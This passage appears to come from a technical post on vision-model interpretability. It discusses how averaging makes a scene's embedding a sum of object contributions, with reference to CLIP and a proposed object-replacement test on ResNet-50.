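If the objects are far enough apart not to affect each other's activations, averaging also makes the scene's vector a sum of contributions from its objects, even though those contributions aren't sums of concept vectors. CLIP's image embeddings have the same pattern. Repeating the object-replacement test on ResNet-50, before and after its final averaging step, would show whether a network trained to classify photographs has learned enough filters of this kind.
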